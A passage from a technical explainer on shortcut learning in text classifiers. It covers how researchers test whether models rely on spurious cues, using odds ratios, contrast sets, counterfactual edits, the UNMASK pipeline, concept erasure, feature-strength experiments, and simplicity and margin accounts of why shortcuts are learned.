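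Enkhbayar applied this to the 512 most active features from one layer of Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews. At a threshold of 0.158, the method selected 129 features. At most 11 features can have scored −0.158 or lower, since 12 would have pushed the ratio above 0.1. The guarantee is only approximate here because the copies are generated as if activations followed a bell curve, a poor fit for features that are often zero.

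The test doesn't justify calling the selected features genuine or the other 75% noise or spurious correlations, as the paper does. A feature can miss the threshold because its association with the label is weak or because another feature carries the same information. A selected feature can still be the kind of spurious correlation that a classifier uses as a shortcut. In the skewed film-review data, a feature for exclamation marks would pass easily, because its association with the label isn't due to chance.

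The test also compares features with the reviews' labels, not with the predictions of a classifier already in use. It can give a developer a shorter list of candidate cues, but to find out whether the classifier relies on one of them, the developer has to change that cue in the text, as *UNMASK* does in its automated search.

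## Testing whether a model uses a cue that the data contain

A developer who suspects that a model relies on a cue can check whether the cue is associated with a label in the data, whether the model makes more errors where the cue and the label disagree, or whether the model's output changes when only the cue changes. The last test gives the strongest evidence of reliance, but it is the hardest to carry out because most edits to a text also change something else.

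### Association in the data

The odds ratio measures how strongly a cue goes with a label:

odds ratio = odds of the label with the cue / odds of the label without it

In the skewed film-review collection, 950 positive and 50 negative reviews end in an exclamation mark, so the odds that a review with the mark is positive are 950/50 = 19. Among reviews without the mark, the odds are 50/950 = 1/19. The odds ratio is therefore 19 ÷ (1/19) = 361, where a value of 1 would mean no association. Unlike the z-statistic, the odds ratio doesn't grow just because there are more texts.

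A high odds ratio doesn't show that the cue is spurious. Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the first stages of *UNMASK*, their automated search for shortcuts, on RewardBench2, a collection of preferred and rejected chatbot answers. Refusals of prompts about personal information had an odds ratio of 161 for being the preferred answer, but refusing may well be the right response to those prompts. An odds ratio also describes only the data, so it doesn't show what any particular model has learned.

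### Errors where the cue and the label disagree

Suppose a developer tests a classifier on 10,000 reviews, and in 500 of them the punctuation conflicts with the opinion. The classifier gets 97% of the other 9,500 right but only 60% of these 500. Its overall accuracy is 95.15%, which gives little hint of the problem. The 60% is itself an estimate, with a 95% margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500) ≈ 0.043

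or about 4 points either way. If only 50 reviews conflicted, the margin would be about 14 points. The developer could still be confident that there was a gap, but the true accuracy on conflicting reviews could be anywhere from 46% to 74%.

Even a precisely measured gap in accuracy may have a cause other than the exclamation mark. Negative reviews with exclamation marks may more often be sarcastic, and positive reviews without them may be lukewarm. A classifier that ignored punctuation would then also do worse on the 500 reviews.

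The gap between average and worst-group accuracy is hard to interpret on the toxic-comment dataset CivilComments. BERT averaged 92.6% there, but scored only 59.0% on toxic comments that mention Christians, the worst of the 16 groups that Ravuru and Srivastava formed from two labels and eight identities. Yet when they edited religious words and other suspected cues out of comments, BERT's probability for "toxic" fell by 43 points on average. If BERT treats religious words as a sign of toxicity, it should catch toxic comments about Christians more easily. The low score in that group therefore probably has another cause, such as hostility that is hard to recognise.

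Paired edits can show whether a model makes errors because it relies on the cue or because the reviews are hard to classify. The developer takes the 500 reviews whose punctuation conflicts with the opinion and changes only the punctuation, so that the two agree. The table gives two hypothetical results.

| Explanation | Wrong before, right after | Right before, wrong after | Accuracy after the edit |
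|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier relies on the mark | 170 | 5 | 93% |
| The reviews are harder | 12 | 10 | 60% |

The edit doesn't change the words, so sarcasm or faint praise can't explain a rise to 93%. If the edit had no real effect, the few predictions that changed would split about evenly between corrections and new errors. A result between the two rows, such as 80% after the edit, would suggest that both explanations are partly true.

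### Edits that change the correct label

Punctuation is unusually easy to edit. Another option is to leave the suspected cues in place and change the correct label, as Srikanth and Rudinger did when they rewrote premises. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, turned this into a general method. A contrast set for a test example x with label y is a sample of nearby texts:

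C(x) = a sample of texts x′ with d(x, x′) < ε, usually chosen so that y′ ≠ y

Here d is a distance between texts, ε is a small limit and y′ is the correct label of x′. No formula for d captures meaning well, so experts, usually the people who built the dataset, judge which edits are small. They write the edits without looking at a model's answers so that the set doesn't reflect one model's weaknesses. For example, an editor changed a complaint that a film "fails miserably to create any meaningful connection" into praise for the "deep connection" it creates. A model that relied on words the editor did not change would give the same answer as before.

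Gardner and colleagues count a model as consistent on a set only if it labels the original and every edited version correctly. Across ten datasets, scores fell by 5 to 26 points. The table shows three text-classification tasks. In Perspectrum, the model decides whether a statement supports or opposes a claim, and in BoolQ, it answers yes-or-no questions about a passage.

| Dataset and model | Original | Edited | Consistent | People, original | People, edited |
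|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb film reviews, BERT | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| Perspectrum, RoBERTa | 90.3% | 85.7% | 78.8% | 91.5% | 90.3% |
| BoolQ, RoBERTa | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% | – | – |

The results for people make it unlikely that the edited reviews were simply harder. On IMDb, BERT mislabeled at least one version in 22.2% of the pairs, which is almost the sum of its error rates on originals (6.2%) and edits (15.8%). If the 6.2% rate also holds for the reviews that the experts edited, BERT almost never got both versions wrong, so in nearly all the failed pairs it gave both versions the same label. This would happen if BERT relied on a cue that the edits left unchanged, or if it failed to understand the new wording.

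Contrast sets can show that a model is wrong about texts similar to a particular example, but not which cue caused the error. A model that passes may still be wrong about other similar texts, because nobody can write them all. Gardner and colleagues describe contrast sets as having "solely negative predictive power".

Crowd workers can produce such edits in larger numbers. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid workers to reverse the sentiment of about 2,400 film reviews while keeping them coherent and avoiding unnecessary changes. One worker changed a rating from 3 stars to 8 and replaced "worst" with "wildest". The table shows how classifiers trained on 1,707 original reviews performed on the original and edited test reviews.

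| Classifier | Original reviews | Revised reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier using word frequencies | 80.0% | 51.0% |
| LSTM without pretraining | 79.3% | 55.7% |
| BERT | 87.4% | 82.2% |

The linear classifier scored 51%, near chance, because it responded to the edits about as strongly as to the rest of the review. A classifier that used only the unedited words would have kept its old answers and scored about 20%. The linear classifier gave high weights to words such as "romantic" for positive reviews and "horror" for negative ones, which workers had no reason to change. BERT's predictions mostly matched the revised opinion.

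BERT did much worse on natural language inference. After fine-tuning on all of SNLI, it scored 90.4% on the original pairs and 54.3% on pairs whose premise workers had rewritten to change the label. A classifier given only the hypothesis scored 15.4% on the rewritten pairs, so BERT clearly used the premise, but not reliably. Some of the new premises were strange, which may account for part of the drop. For example, one worker made "a tall person on a bike" follow from a description of a cyclist by placing the cyclist in a competition for people over seven feet tall.

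### What the editors leave unchanged

Developers can also train on edited texts. When Kaushik and colleagues added the edited reviews to the training set, words such as "horror" appeared equally often with both labels and so stopped predicting either. Training on edited texts can also make a model ignore features it should use, if the editors happened not to change them.

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) gives an example in which two children are eating a pizza. One editor turns an entailed hypothesis into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking", but another could have changed "two children" to "three children". If the training data contain only the first kind of edit, "two children" appears equally often with each label, as a spurious cue would.

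They worked this out for a linear model with three groups of features: intended features that the editors change, intended features that they don't, and spurious ones. In their setting, training on the edited data gives a larger error than training on the original data if

‖μ₁‖² < (1 + √13) / 6 ≈ 0.77

where ‖μ₁‖² is the share of the intended signal in the features that the editors change. Editing half of what matters could therefore be worse than editing nothing, at least in this simplified model.

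The same problem appeared with RoBERTa fine-tuned on SNLI. Each training set had 1,400 pairs. Each edited set contained 700 originals and 700 edits of a single type, and the comparison set contained only ordinary SNLI pairs.

| Training data | Tested on replaced words | Tested on inserted words | Tested on changed negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 69.3% |
| Edits that replace words | 79.7% | 68.6% | 66.0% |
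| Edits that insert words | 67.8% | 79.3% | 55.0% |

Each kind of edit helped on tests of the same kind and hurt on the others. Using more kinds of edit improved accuracy on MultiNLI, but RoBERTa trained on a mixed set still reached only 70.0% there, compared with 73.8% when trained on ordinary pairs. Workers also often created contradictions by adding a negation, which strengthened the existing association between negation and contradiction. On MultiNLI pairs that contained a negation but were not contradictions, accuracy fell from 63.3% with ordinary training data to 55.7% with edited data.

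Joshi and He studied edits as training data, but their results are also relevant to edits used as tests. If a test set contains only a few kinds of edit, it measures a model's sensitivity only to those kinds. A word that the editors left unchanged isn't necessarily spurious, since they may have picked the easiest of several ways to change the label.

### How UNMASK finds and tests cues

Contrast sets leave open which cue caused a failure. Ravuru and Srivastava started from named cues instead, and removed each one while trying to keep the label the same. They applied the following procedure to BERT and RoBERTa models trained on MultiNLI:

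1. **Propose cues.** GPT-4o reads 5,000 training pairs in small batches, without their labels, and suggests surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair, such as whether the two sentences share more than two words.
2. **Check the code.** A second model, Qwen3-32B, compares the code's output with the description, and GPT-4o corrects mistakes. The researchers then merge patterns that have similar descriptions and occur in mostly the same pairs. This reduced 625 suggestions to 172.
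3. **Test the association.** For each pattern and label, Fisher's exact test gives the probability of such a strong association arising by chance. A correction limits the share of false discoveries among the many tests. A cue must have an odds ratio of at least 1.5 in 70% of the data and again in the held-out 30%. The researchers keep the ten with the best combined score for strength, frequency and precision.
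4. **Compare errors.** They take pairs that contain the cue but have a different correct label, and check whether the model predicts the associated label more often than it does without the cue.
5. **Edit and verify.** GPT-4o rewrites pairs to remove the cue. The code checks that the cue is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the new pair without seeing the intended answer. If either check fails, GPT-4o receives feedback and tries again, up to a fixed limit.

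For every accepted edit, they calculate how far the model's probability for the associated label moves:

Δp = p(label | edited pair) − p(label | original pair)

If the probability of contradiction falls from 90% to 75%, for example, Δp is −15 points. They then average over all n edits and calculate

t = average Δp / (standard deviation of Δp / √n)

A cue counts as confirmed if the average shift is below −3 points and the t-test gives a probability under 1% of such a result by chance alone. The table shows six of the ten cues, with BERT's average shift for each.

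| Cue | Associated label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Average shift | Confirmed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | Both |
| Negation word in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | Both |
| "There", "is", "was" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | BERT only |
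| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "nothing" | Contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 | BERT only |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | Neither |

The edits confirmed that BERT uses nine of the ten cues and RoBERTa uses six, and the results were the same in all three training runs of each model. All ten cues had passed the comparison of errors in both models, so a developer who stopped there would have concluded that the two models rely on the same cues.

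### How much the confirmed cues prove

Ravuru and Srivastava present the last row as evidence that a high odds ratio doesn't guarantee that a model uses a cue. That is true, but this cue is weak evidence for it. Its average shift of −7.4 points is larger than the shift for the confirmed cue two rows above it. They estimate that, with only 27 pairs, the test had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size they measured. The high odds ratio also rests on very few examples, since the published percentages imply that only about six held-out pairs contained the cue, five of them contradictions. It is more accurate to say that the test didn't show reliance than that neither model uses the cue.

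RoBERTa's result for another cue is better evidence that a model does not always use a cue the data contain. The cue was "no" or "none" after a premise with "there" or "is", and it had an odds ratio of 5.39. On the same 78 edited pairs, RoBERTa's average shift was almost zero (t = −0.11), while BERT's was clearly negative (t = −3.13).

A shift can also come from an edit that accidentally changes the correct label. A human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and judged that 94 kept the label, including 45 of the 50 inference pairs. The five inference pairs that failed were borderline cases, such as "never" softened to "rarely". But if one edit in ten turned a contradiction into a neutral pair, a perfect model would lower its probability of contradiction by nearly 100 points on those edits. The average shift would then be close to −10 points without any reliance on the cue. Most of the shifts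 in the table are not much larger than that.

If the 78 edits had often changed the meaning, RoBERTa, the more accurate model, should also have changed its predictions, so label errors can't easily explain BERT's shift on those pairs. For cues that shifted both models' predictions, label errors may still be part of the explanation. Difficulty may be too, since a pair with fewer shared words may require the model to recognise a paraphrase. Making equally large edits that leave the cue in place would be a useful control.

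Another limit is that GPT-4o removes several cues at once when a pair contains more than one. In one published example, the hypothesis was that temples in Nepal can't use the pagoda form because "no one knows this construction style". GPT-4o changed the ending to "this construction style is unknown", replaced "neither" and "nor" with "cannot", and deleted two uses of "all" from the premise. This rewrite removed four of the ten cues, so we can't tell from the shift which of them mattered. Ravuru and Srivastava accept that each measured effect is an upper bound on what a single cue contributes. The nine cues confirmed in BERT may reflect only a few distinct shortcuts, such as treating overlap as entailment and negation as contradiction.

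The same example may understate BERT's reliance on the cue in one respect. "Cannot" still expresses negation, but the code counts the cue as removed because its list contains "can't" and not "cannot". If BERT responds to negation in general, its prediction may barely change.

Writing cues as code makes them easy to inspect and reuse. On CivilComments, the researchers used them in place of hand-labelled groups to refit BERT's last layer, which raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%. But this approach excludes cues such as topic and tone, which have no simple test in code. The bias that Zhou and colleagues found for reviews mentioning music, for example, would be hard to capture without a word list that covered the topic well.

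The procedure also can't show whether a confirmed cue is spurious. On CivilComments, insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect of any cue, and removing them lowered the probability of "toxic" by 67 points. But insults are part of what makes a comment toxic, so a good classifier should respond to them.

### Why sentiment words appeared to have no effect

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the procedure on two collections of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDb. It identified sentiment words such as "excellent" and "terrible" as possible cues, with average odds ratios of about 5. Five cues on SST-2 and eight on IMDb appeared in enough reviews to be tested. The edits confirmed none of them, with average shifts of −0.3 points on SST-2 and −0.7 on IMDb. The researchers expected this because reviewers use sentiment words to express the opinion that the classifier is supposed to detect.

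That explanation is wrong because a cue can be genuine without the model relying on it. If a classifier relied on "excellent" as a genuine sign of praise, removing the word should lower the probability it assigns to "positive". The insults in CivilComments are just as closely tied to their label, and removing them had the largest effect.

A likelier explanation is that the edited reviews still expressed the same opinion. The procedure accepts an edit only if the label stays the same, so a positive review must remain positive after "excellent" is removed. IMDb reviews average 231 tokens, and positive ones usually contain other praise. SST-2 sentences average only 19 tokens, so GPT-4o may often have had to add praise in different words, even though its instructions forbid simple synonyms. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) notes that testing one cause at a time will miss causes that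 have such substitutes.

The null result shows that the tested words didn't determine BERT's predictions when the opinion stayed the same. A classifier that understood the reviews would behave this way, but so would one that only counted positive and negative words, because losing one of many positive words would hardly change the total. The evidence also comes from a single training run of one model.

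Short reviews with only one opinion word would better distinguish a classifier that counts words from one that uses the opinion expressed. A tester could compare "The acting is excellent" with "The acting is not excellent" and "Nobody could call the acting excellent". The word counter might label all three positive, whereas the other classifier should change its answer for the last two.

### Erasing a concept from the activations

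Some cues are hard to remove from a text without rewriting it, so researchers sometimes remove them from the model's activations instead. They train a linear probe to detect the cue, then delete the direction that the probe uses. If h is the list of activations and w is the probe's list of weights, the edited activations are

h′ = h − ((w · h) / (w · w)) w

and the rest of the model runs on h′. A change in the output suggests that the model was using the deleted information.

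The danger is that the deleted direction may also carry something else. Suppose a film-review classifier has one activation for opinion and one for punctuation, and its score is simply the opinion. An enthusiastic review with an exclamation mark has activations (1, 1) and scores 1. Deleting the true punctuation direction, (0, 1), leaves the score at 1. But if the probe learned from reviews where praise and exclamation marks usually occur together, it might find the direction (0.6, 0.8). Deleting that direction gives activations of (0.16, −0.12), and the score drops from 1 to 0.16. An analyst could wrongly conclude that the classifier relies on punctuation. (These numbers are invented.)

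Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) included controls for this kind of damage in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a probe, deleted the directions it used, and repeated this until no new probe could detect the property. For one control, they deleted the same number of random directions. The table shows how accurately BERT predicted words in a text before and after these deletions.

| Erased property | Directions deleted | Before | After erasure | After random deletion |
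|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 585 | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe could identify the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer. Erasing this information did not hurt the model's performance, so its last layer evidently didn't need it. In the part-of-speech test, random deletion lowered performance by 38 points, so only the further 44 points lost by erasing part-of-speech information are evidence that the model relied on it.

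A further control gave the erased property back to the model and retrained the output layer. This restored accuracy for most properties, but for the grammatical relations between words, which took 738 directions to erase, accuracy rose only from 7% to 74%. The deletion must have removed other useful information too. Barez and colleagues also note that the test assumes a method can remove one property without removing anything else.

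Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured how far this assumption holds. They changed BERT's information about whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural, then used separately trained probes to check the result. Completeness is how fully an intervention changes the target property, and selectivity is how little it changes another one. Both run from 0 to 1, and the team combined them as

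reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

Repeated deletion, the method that Elazar and colleagues used, scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity, which gives a reliability of 0.46. A related method that switches the activations from singular to plural, instead of deleting grammatical number, scored 1.00 and 0.72, for a reliability of 0.83. Canby and colleagues suggest that deletion scores poorly because it produces activations that match no real sentence, since an English subject can't lack number. Stronger interventions can change more of what they should leave alone, so they aren't always better. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) warns that it may then be impossible to tell whether the model's behaviour changed because of the target property or because of these unintended changes.

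When Ravuru and Srivastava removed sentiment words from IMDb reviews, BERT's predictions hardly changed, but erasing the corresponding directions from its activations lowered accuracy from 92.1% to 72.2%. The directions for words like "excellent" and "terrible" probably overlap with the direction for the reviewer's opinion, so erasing them removed much of what the classifier needed. Editing the text removed only some of the words that expressed the opinion, so the opinion was still in the text.

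## Which cue a classifier learns when several fit the data

Editing texts or activations can show which cues a trained model relies on, but not why training led it to those cues. To study that, researchers train a classifier on texts where two cues always agree, then test it on texts where they conflict. Geirhos and colleagues did the same with pictures, using training images with all the stars in one pair of corners and all the moons in the other.

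Suppose every training passage that contains code is in Spanish and every passage of ordinary prose is in English. A classifier can learn to detect code or to detect Spanish, and either rule labels all the training passages correctly.

| | Spanish | English |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Training, class X | Test only |
| Prose | Test only | Training, class Y |

To test which rule a model favours when the data fit more than one, researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on passages that could be classified either by language or by whether they were prose or code. The model classified by language, putting Spanish prose in class X and English code in class Y.

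### Detecting a feature and preferring it

A model may follow one cue only because it can't detect the other. To rule this out, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues first gave each model control tasks in which a single feature determined the label (*Learning Which Features Matter*, 2020). They measured a model's preference between two features only if it had passed the controls for both.

They paired each of four linguistic features with each of five surface features, which gave 20 tasks. One linguistic feature was whether the main verb ends in "-ing", which is true of "Cats who eat mice are purring" but not of "Cats who are eating mice purr". One surface feature was whether "the" comes before "a". A score of 1 meant the model always followed the linguistic feature when the two conflicted, and −1 meant it always followed the surface feature.

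RoBERTa models with little pretraining could learn the linguistic features in the control tasks but strongly preferred the surface features when both fit the training data. The standard RoBERTa-base, pretrained on about 30 billion words, preferred the linguistic features fairly regularly. In other runs, between 0.1% and 1% of the ambiguous training sentences were replaced with ones that fit only the linguistic rule. Models with more pretraining generally needed fewer of these sentences to adopt that rule.

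### Giving each feature a strength

Experiments from 2026 extended the design to 37 text features, including language, capital letters, hedging, emotional tone and lying. They tested whether one number per feature could predict which of two features a classifier would learn. The researchers could build all four kinds of passage for 663 pairs of features. They trained classifiers on each pair twice, for example once to separate Spanish code from English prose and once to separate English code from Spanish prose, which made 1,326 contests. Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, wrote most of the passages, using the same topics for both classes, and the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked that each passage had the required features.

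If p is the probability that the model assigns to the class indicated by feature A, the log-odds of following A over B are log(p / (1 − p)). The researchers averaged this over the two kinds of conflicting passage and found that

mean log-odds of following A over B ≈ strength of A − strength of B

Suppose, in an invented example, that language has a strength of 6 and code a strength of 1. The mean log-odds of following language over code should then be about 5, or a probability of 99.3%. A third feature with a strength of 3 should have mean log-odds of about -3 against language and 2 against code. Chess ratings are similar in that the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result of their game.

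The researchers tested the rule by estimating the strengths without one pair and using them to predict that pair's winner. The predictions were right for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes trained on activations averaged over the passage. Differences in passage length predicted the winner only 53% of the time, and differences in vocabulary about 67%.

Language and leetspeak (replacing letters with digits, such as "3" for "e") were among the strongest features. Lying, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and harmfulness were among the weakest. In one test of emotional tone against lying, the fine-tuned model was given a passage that attributed the tides to clockwork engines under the Atlantic. Every sentence was false, but the model classified the passage by its flat tone, with log-odds of 5.6. Safety probes may fail on data from new sources partly because almost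 any other regularity in the training data could be easier to learn than the behaviour itself.

A low strength for lying could mean that the model can't detect false statements, or that it can but relies more on other cues. Control tasks like those of Warstadt and colleagues can show which is true. All the safety-related features, especially harmfulness, were stronger in the much larger Qwen3.6-27B after fine-tuning than in the small model. That would make sense if the small model relied less on these features partly because it was less able to detect them.

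### Why probes and fine-tuning disagree

Simple geometry explains why the rule works so well for probes. Suppose that feature A adds a list of numbers a to a passage's average activations when it is present and subtracts a when it is absent, and that feature B does the same with b. If A and B always occur together in training, the two classes have average activations of a + b and −(a + b), so a simple probe measures how far a passage lies in the direction a + b. A passage with A but not B has activations a − b, and its score is

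(a + b) · (a − b) = |a|² − |b|²

The score is positive if A changes the activations more than B does. It is also the difference between two numbers, each belonging to one feature, as the strength rule requires. Real probes largely behaved this way. How much a feature changed the average activations was a good guide to its strength.

This was a poorer guide for fine-tuning. The rank correlation between a feature's strength in the two methods was only 0.63, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Some cues that appeared in only one place in the passage, such as a planted word, were much stronger in fine-tuning than their effect on the average activations suggested. The researchers suspect that a fine-tuned model learns to attend to such a cue directly, but couldn't confirm it.

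### Naming the intended feature

A developer who knows which feature the classifier should use can name it in the prompt. In the same experiments, this usually made fine-tuned models rely more on the named feature, even when they had previously favoured another one. In the 27-billion-parameter model, it also worked when the named feature was lying. Probes barely shifted towards the named feature, although the instruction came before the passage and could have affected how the model processed it. The instruction evidently changed the model's answer much more than its representation of the passage.

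Exaggerating the weaker feature also affected fine-tuned models more than probes. For example, turning every sentence of a lying passage into an outrageous lie increased the feature's influence on fine-tuned models. Across all such changes, the log-odds moved towards the weaker feature by an average of 3.7 in fine-tuned models and 0.22 in probes. The winning feature changed in only one of 663 probe contests.

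Instructions also have mixed results with models that learn from examples in the prompt. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) tested two versions of GPT-3 on prompts whose 16 examples fit two rules. In one set, positive film reviews were labelled 1 and negative restaurant reviews were labelled 0. Both versions usually relied on sentiment rather than topic, length or final punctuation. On natural language inference, the original GPT-3 tended to rely on surface cues such as word overlap, while the version trained to follow instructions relied more on the intended relation between the sentences.

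The table shows how often the two versions followed the alternative feature, such as length or punctuation, when it conflicted with the dataset's usual label.

| Prompt | Original GPT-3 | Instruction-tuned GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| With an instruction naming the feature | 44.5% | 54.7% |
| With an explanation after each example | 61.2% | 64.3% |

The instruction helped only the version of the model trained to follow instructions. Even that version kept classifying by sentiment when Si and colleagues told it to use punctuation, and adding examples that fit only the punctuation rule didn't change this. Most developers would want this strong preference for sentiment, but it would be a problem for anyone who wanted the model to use a different feature.

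### Where one number per feature isn't enough

In a few cases, the winner depended on which values of the two features occurred together in training, so the features' strengths alone did not decide it. The fine-tuned model learned mood when its training passages were either confident and happy or hedged and sad, but it learned confidence when they were either confident and sad or hedged and happy. Reversing the correlation also changed the winner between sycophancy and hedging. This usually happened with features that were already correlated in the model's activations, but many correlated pairs did not show the effect, and the researchers found no explanation. It almost never happened with probes. The geometric account predicts that it can't, because a probe trained on the reversed data points along a − b and the conflicting passage becomes a + b, so their product is the same as before.

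When two features were evenly matched, the model in about 40% of fine-tuning runs gave nearly every passage the same label and used neither feature. Retraining on the same data sometimes changed which feature the model used, much as BERT's accuracy on HANS varied with the random seed.

Breaking the correlation usually helped. The researchers added one of the two conflicting groups to the training data, labelled by the weaker, intended feature, and tested the model on the other group. For example, if language was the stronger feature and code the intended one, they might add Spanish prose and test on English code. In 69% of feature pairs, the model then generally labelled the remaining group by the intended feature. It consistently failed to do so when the difference in strength was more than about 12.7, and most of these failures involved safety-related behaviours such as lying.

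The author had serious doubts about these experiments. An AI system ran most of the work from a person's ideas, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The author thought it more likely than not that at least one conclusion was wrong, but put the chance that the overall account was right at about 80%. The author worried most about the passages, having only spot-checked them. If Claude Haiku, which wrote them, expresses lying less distinctly than hedging, part of the ranking reflects Haiku's writing rather than the models that learned from it. Probes gave almost identical rankings in four other language models, but this doesn't rule out the problem, because flawed passages could skew the results for all of them in the same way.

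### Simplicity

A ranking of features predicts which cue a classifier will learn but doesn't explain why. One proposed explanation is that neural networks tend to learn simple rules. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes as well as the feature allows. One piece is enough if all positive examples have values above zero and all negative ones have values below it, but the boundary needs six if the classes alternate in seven bands.

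Networks trained on artificial data with one simple feature and many banded ones used only the simple feature. Shuffling the values of all the banded features left the predictions unchanged, even when there were 249 of them. The networks still used only the simple feature when it could classify just 95% of examples correctly and each banded feature could classify all of them. They scored about 95%, but reached 100% when the simple feature was removed. A classifier can therefore rely on a shortcut even when doing so lowers its score on the ordinary test set.

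How simple a cue is for a model depends on what the model has already learned. A rule about the last character of a review is simpler to write down than a rule about the reviewer's opinion, but GPT-3 tended to use the opinion. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) cites earlier work by Lovering and colleagues, who found that a feature's influence depends on how easily it can be extracted from the pretrained model and on how much evidence the fine-tuning data provide for it.

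The amount of data should also affect which cue a classifier learns. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as an attempt to describe the labels in as few bits as possible, counting both the bits needed to describe a rule and those needed to correct its errors. In an invented example, a punctuation rule takes 10 bits to describe and is wrong for 5% of reviews, while an opinion rule takes 1,000 bits and is always right. Correcting the punctuation rule takes about 0.29 bits per review, so the opinion rule needs fewer bits in total after roughly 3,500 reviews. If the two rules agree on every review, there are no errors to correct, and no amount of data favours the opinion rule.

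This account also fits the finding in the 37-feature experiments that the number of counterexamples in the training data mattered rather than their share. With 50 exceptions among 1,000 reviews, the corrections take about 290 bits. With 10,000 reviews, they would take only about 450 bits if there were still 50 exceptions, but about 2,900 if the share stayed at 5%.

### Availability against predictiveness

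In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish how reliably a cue predicts the label from how easily a model can extract it, which they call availability. They built artificial inputs from two cues and controlled each cue's reliability and availability independently. They made a cue more available by multiplying its values by a larger number, and less available by passing it through several random nonlinear layers, which a model had to undo to recover the cue.

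Even the best possible classifier would give some weight to a less reliable cue that adds information. Researchers therefore measured shortcut bias as how much more a model relied on that cue than the best possible classifier would. When one cue was right 90% of the time and the other 85%, networks relied too much on the less reliable cue if its values were 64 times as large. The bias was larger in deeper networks, and purely linear models had little.

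Their theory for a simple network with one nonlinear layer gives the exchange rate between the two properties. The network is more sensitive to the cue with the larger value of

availability × μ

where μ is the distance from the class's average to the boundary, in standard deviations. A cue that is right 90% of the time has a μ of 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a μ of 1.04. The less reliable cue should therefore win once it is about 1.24 times as available. The theory depends on several approximations, so this figure is only a rough guide even for simple networks.

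Availability explains little if researchers infer it from which cue the classifier learns. They need to measure it separately, as with the activation differences for probes. Even then, a cue's availability may be hard to separate from its correlation with the label in real data. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that its measure of a shortcut's availability rises as the shortcut's correlation with the true label increases.

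### Large margins

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, ask why a model would use a shortcut when the intended feature already predicts every label. This happens even when both features are equally simple, so simplicity can't be the whole explanation. They explain it using the margin, which is the model's score for an example, counted as positive if it points to the correct class. When a linear classifier can fit all its training data, ordinary training gradually approaches the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1.

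A small invented example shows how this can favour a shortcut. Suppose a review's opinion is coded as +1 if favourable and −1 if not, and its punctuation as +10 with an exclamation mark and −10 without one. The two have the same sign in every training review except one, which is favourable but has no exclamation mark. That review also has an accidental feature, such as a rare combination of words, coded as 5 there and 0 in every other review.

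| Classifier | Weight on opinion | Weight on mark | Weight on peculiarity | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mark, with the exception memorised | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.17 |
| Smallest possible weights | 0.15 | 0.085 | 0.34 | 0.145 |

All three classifiers give every training review a margin of at least 1. Training favours the third, which relies mostly on the mark. It classifies the exception correctly only because it has memorised that review's peculiarity. Another favourable review without a mark would score 0.15 − 0.85 = −0.7, so the classifier would label it negative.

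Puli and colleagues observed the same pattern with 1,000 artificial examples and 300 features. The classifier labelled all the training data correctly but scored under 40% when the shortcut usually pointed to the wrong class. To fix this, they changed the loss so that very large margins no longer help. The simplest of their four versions adds a penalty proportional to the square of the model's score. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy was between 67.8% and 69.9% with their methods and 60.1% with ordinary training.

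The margin account seems to conflict with the result that linear models have little shortcut bias, but the inputs in that experiment contained only the two cues, so the model had no example-specific features it could use to memorise exceptions. The account also seems to conflict with the simplicity experiments, in which networks relied on a simple feature even when combining it with the complex ones would have given a larger margin. However, the complex features in those experiments required a nonlinear boundary, while both cues in the margin experiments were linear. The accounts may therefore describe different obstacles to learning the intended feature, and none of them yet predicts the ranking of the 37 text features.

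### Classifiers that model the whole text

The usual classifier is discriminative, which means that it learns the probability of a label given the text. A generative classifier learns the probability of the text given each label, then chooses the label that makes the text most likely. With a language model, developers put a label token before the text and compute

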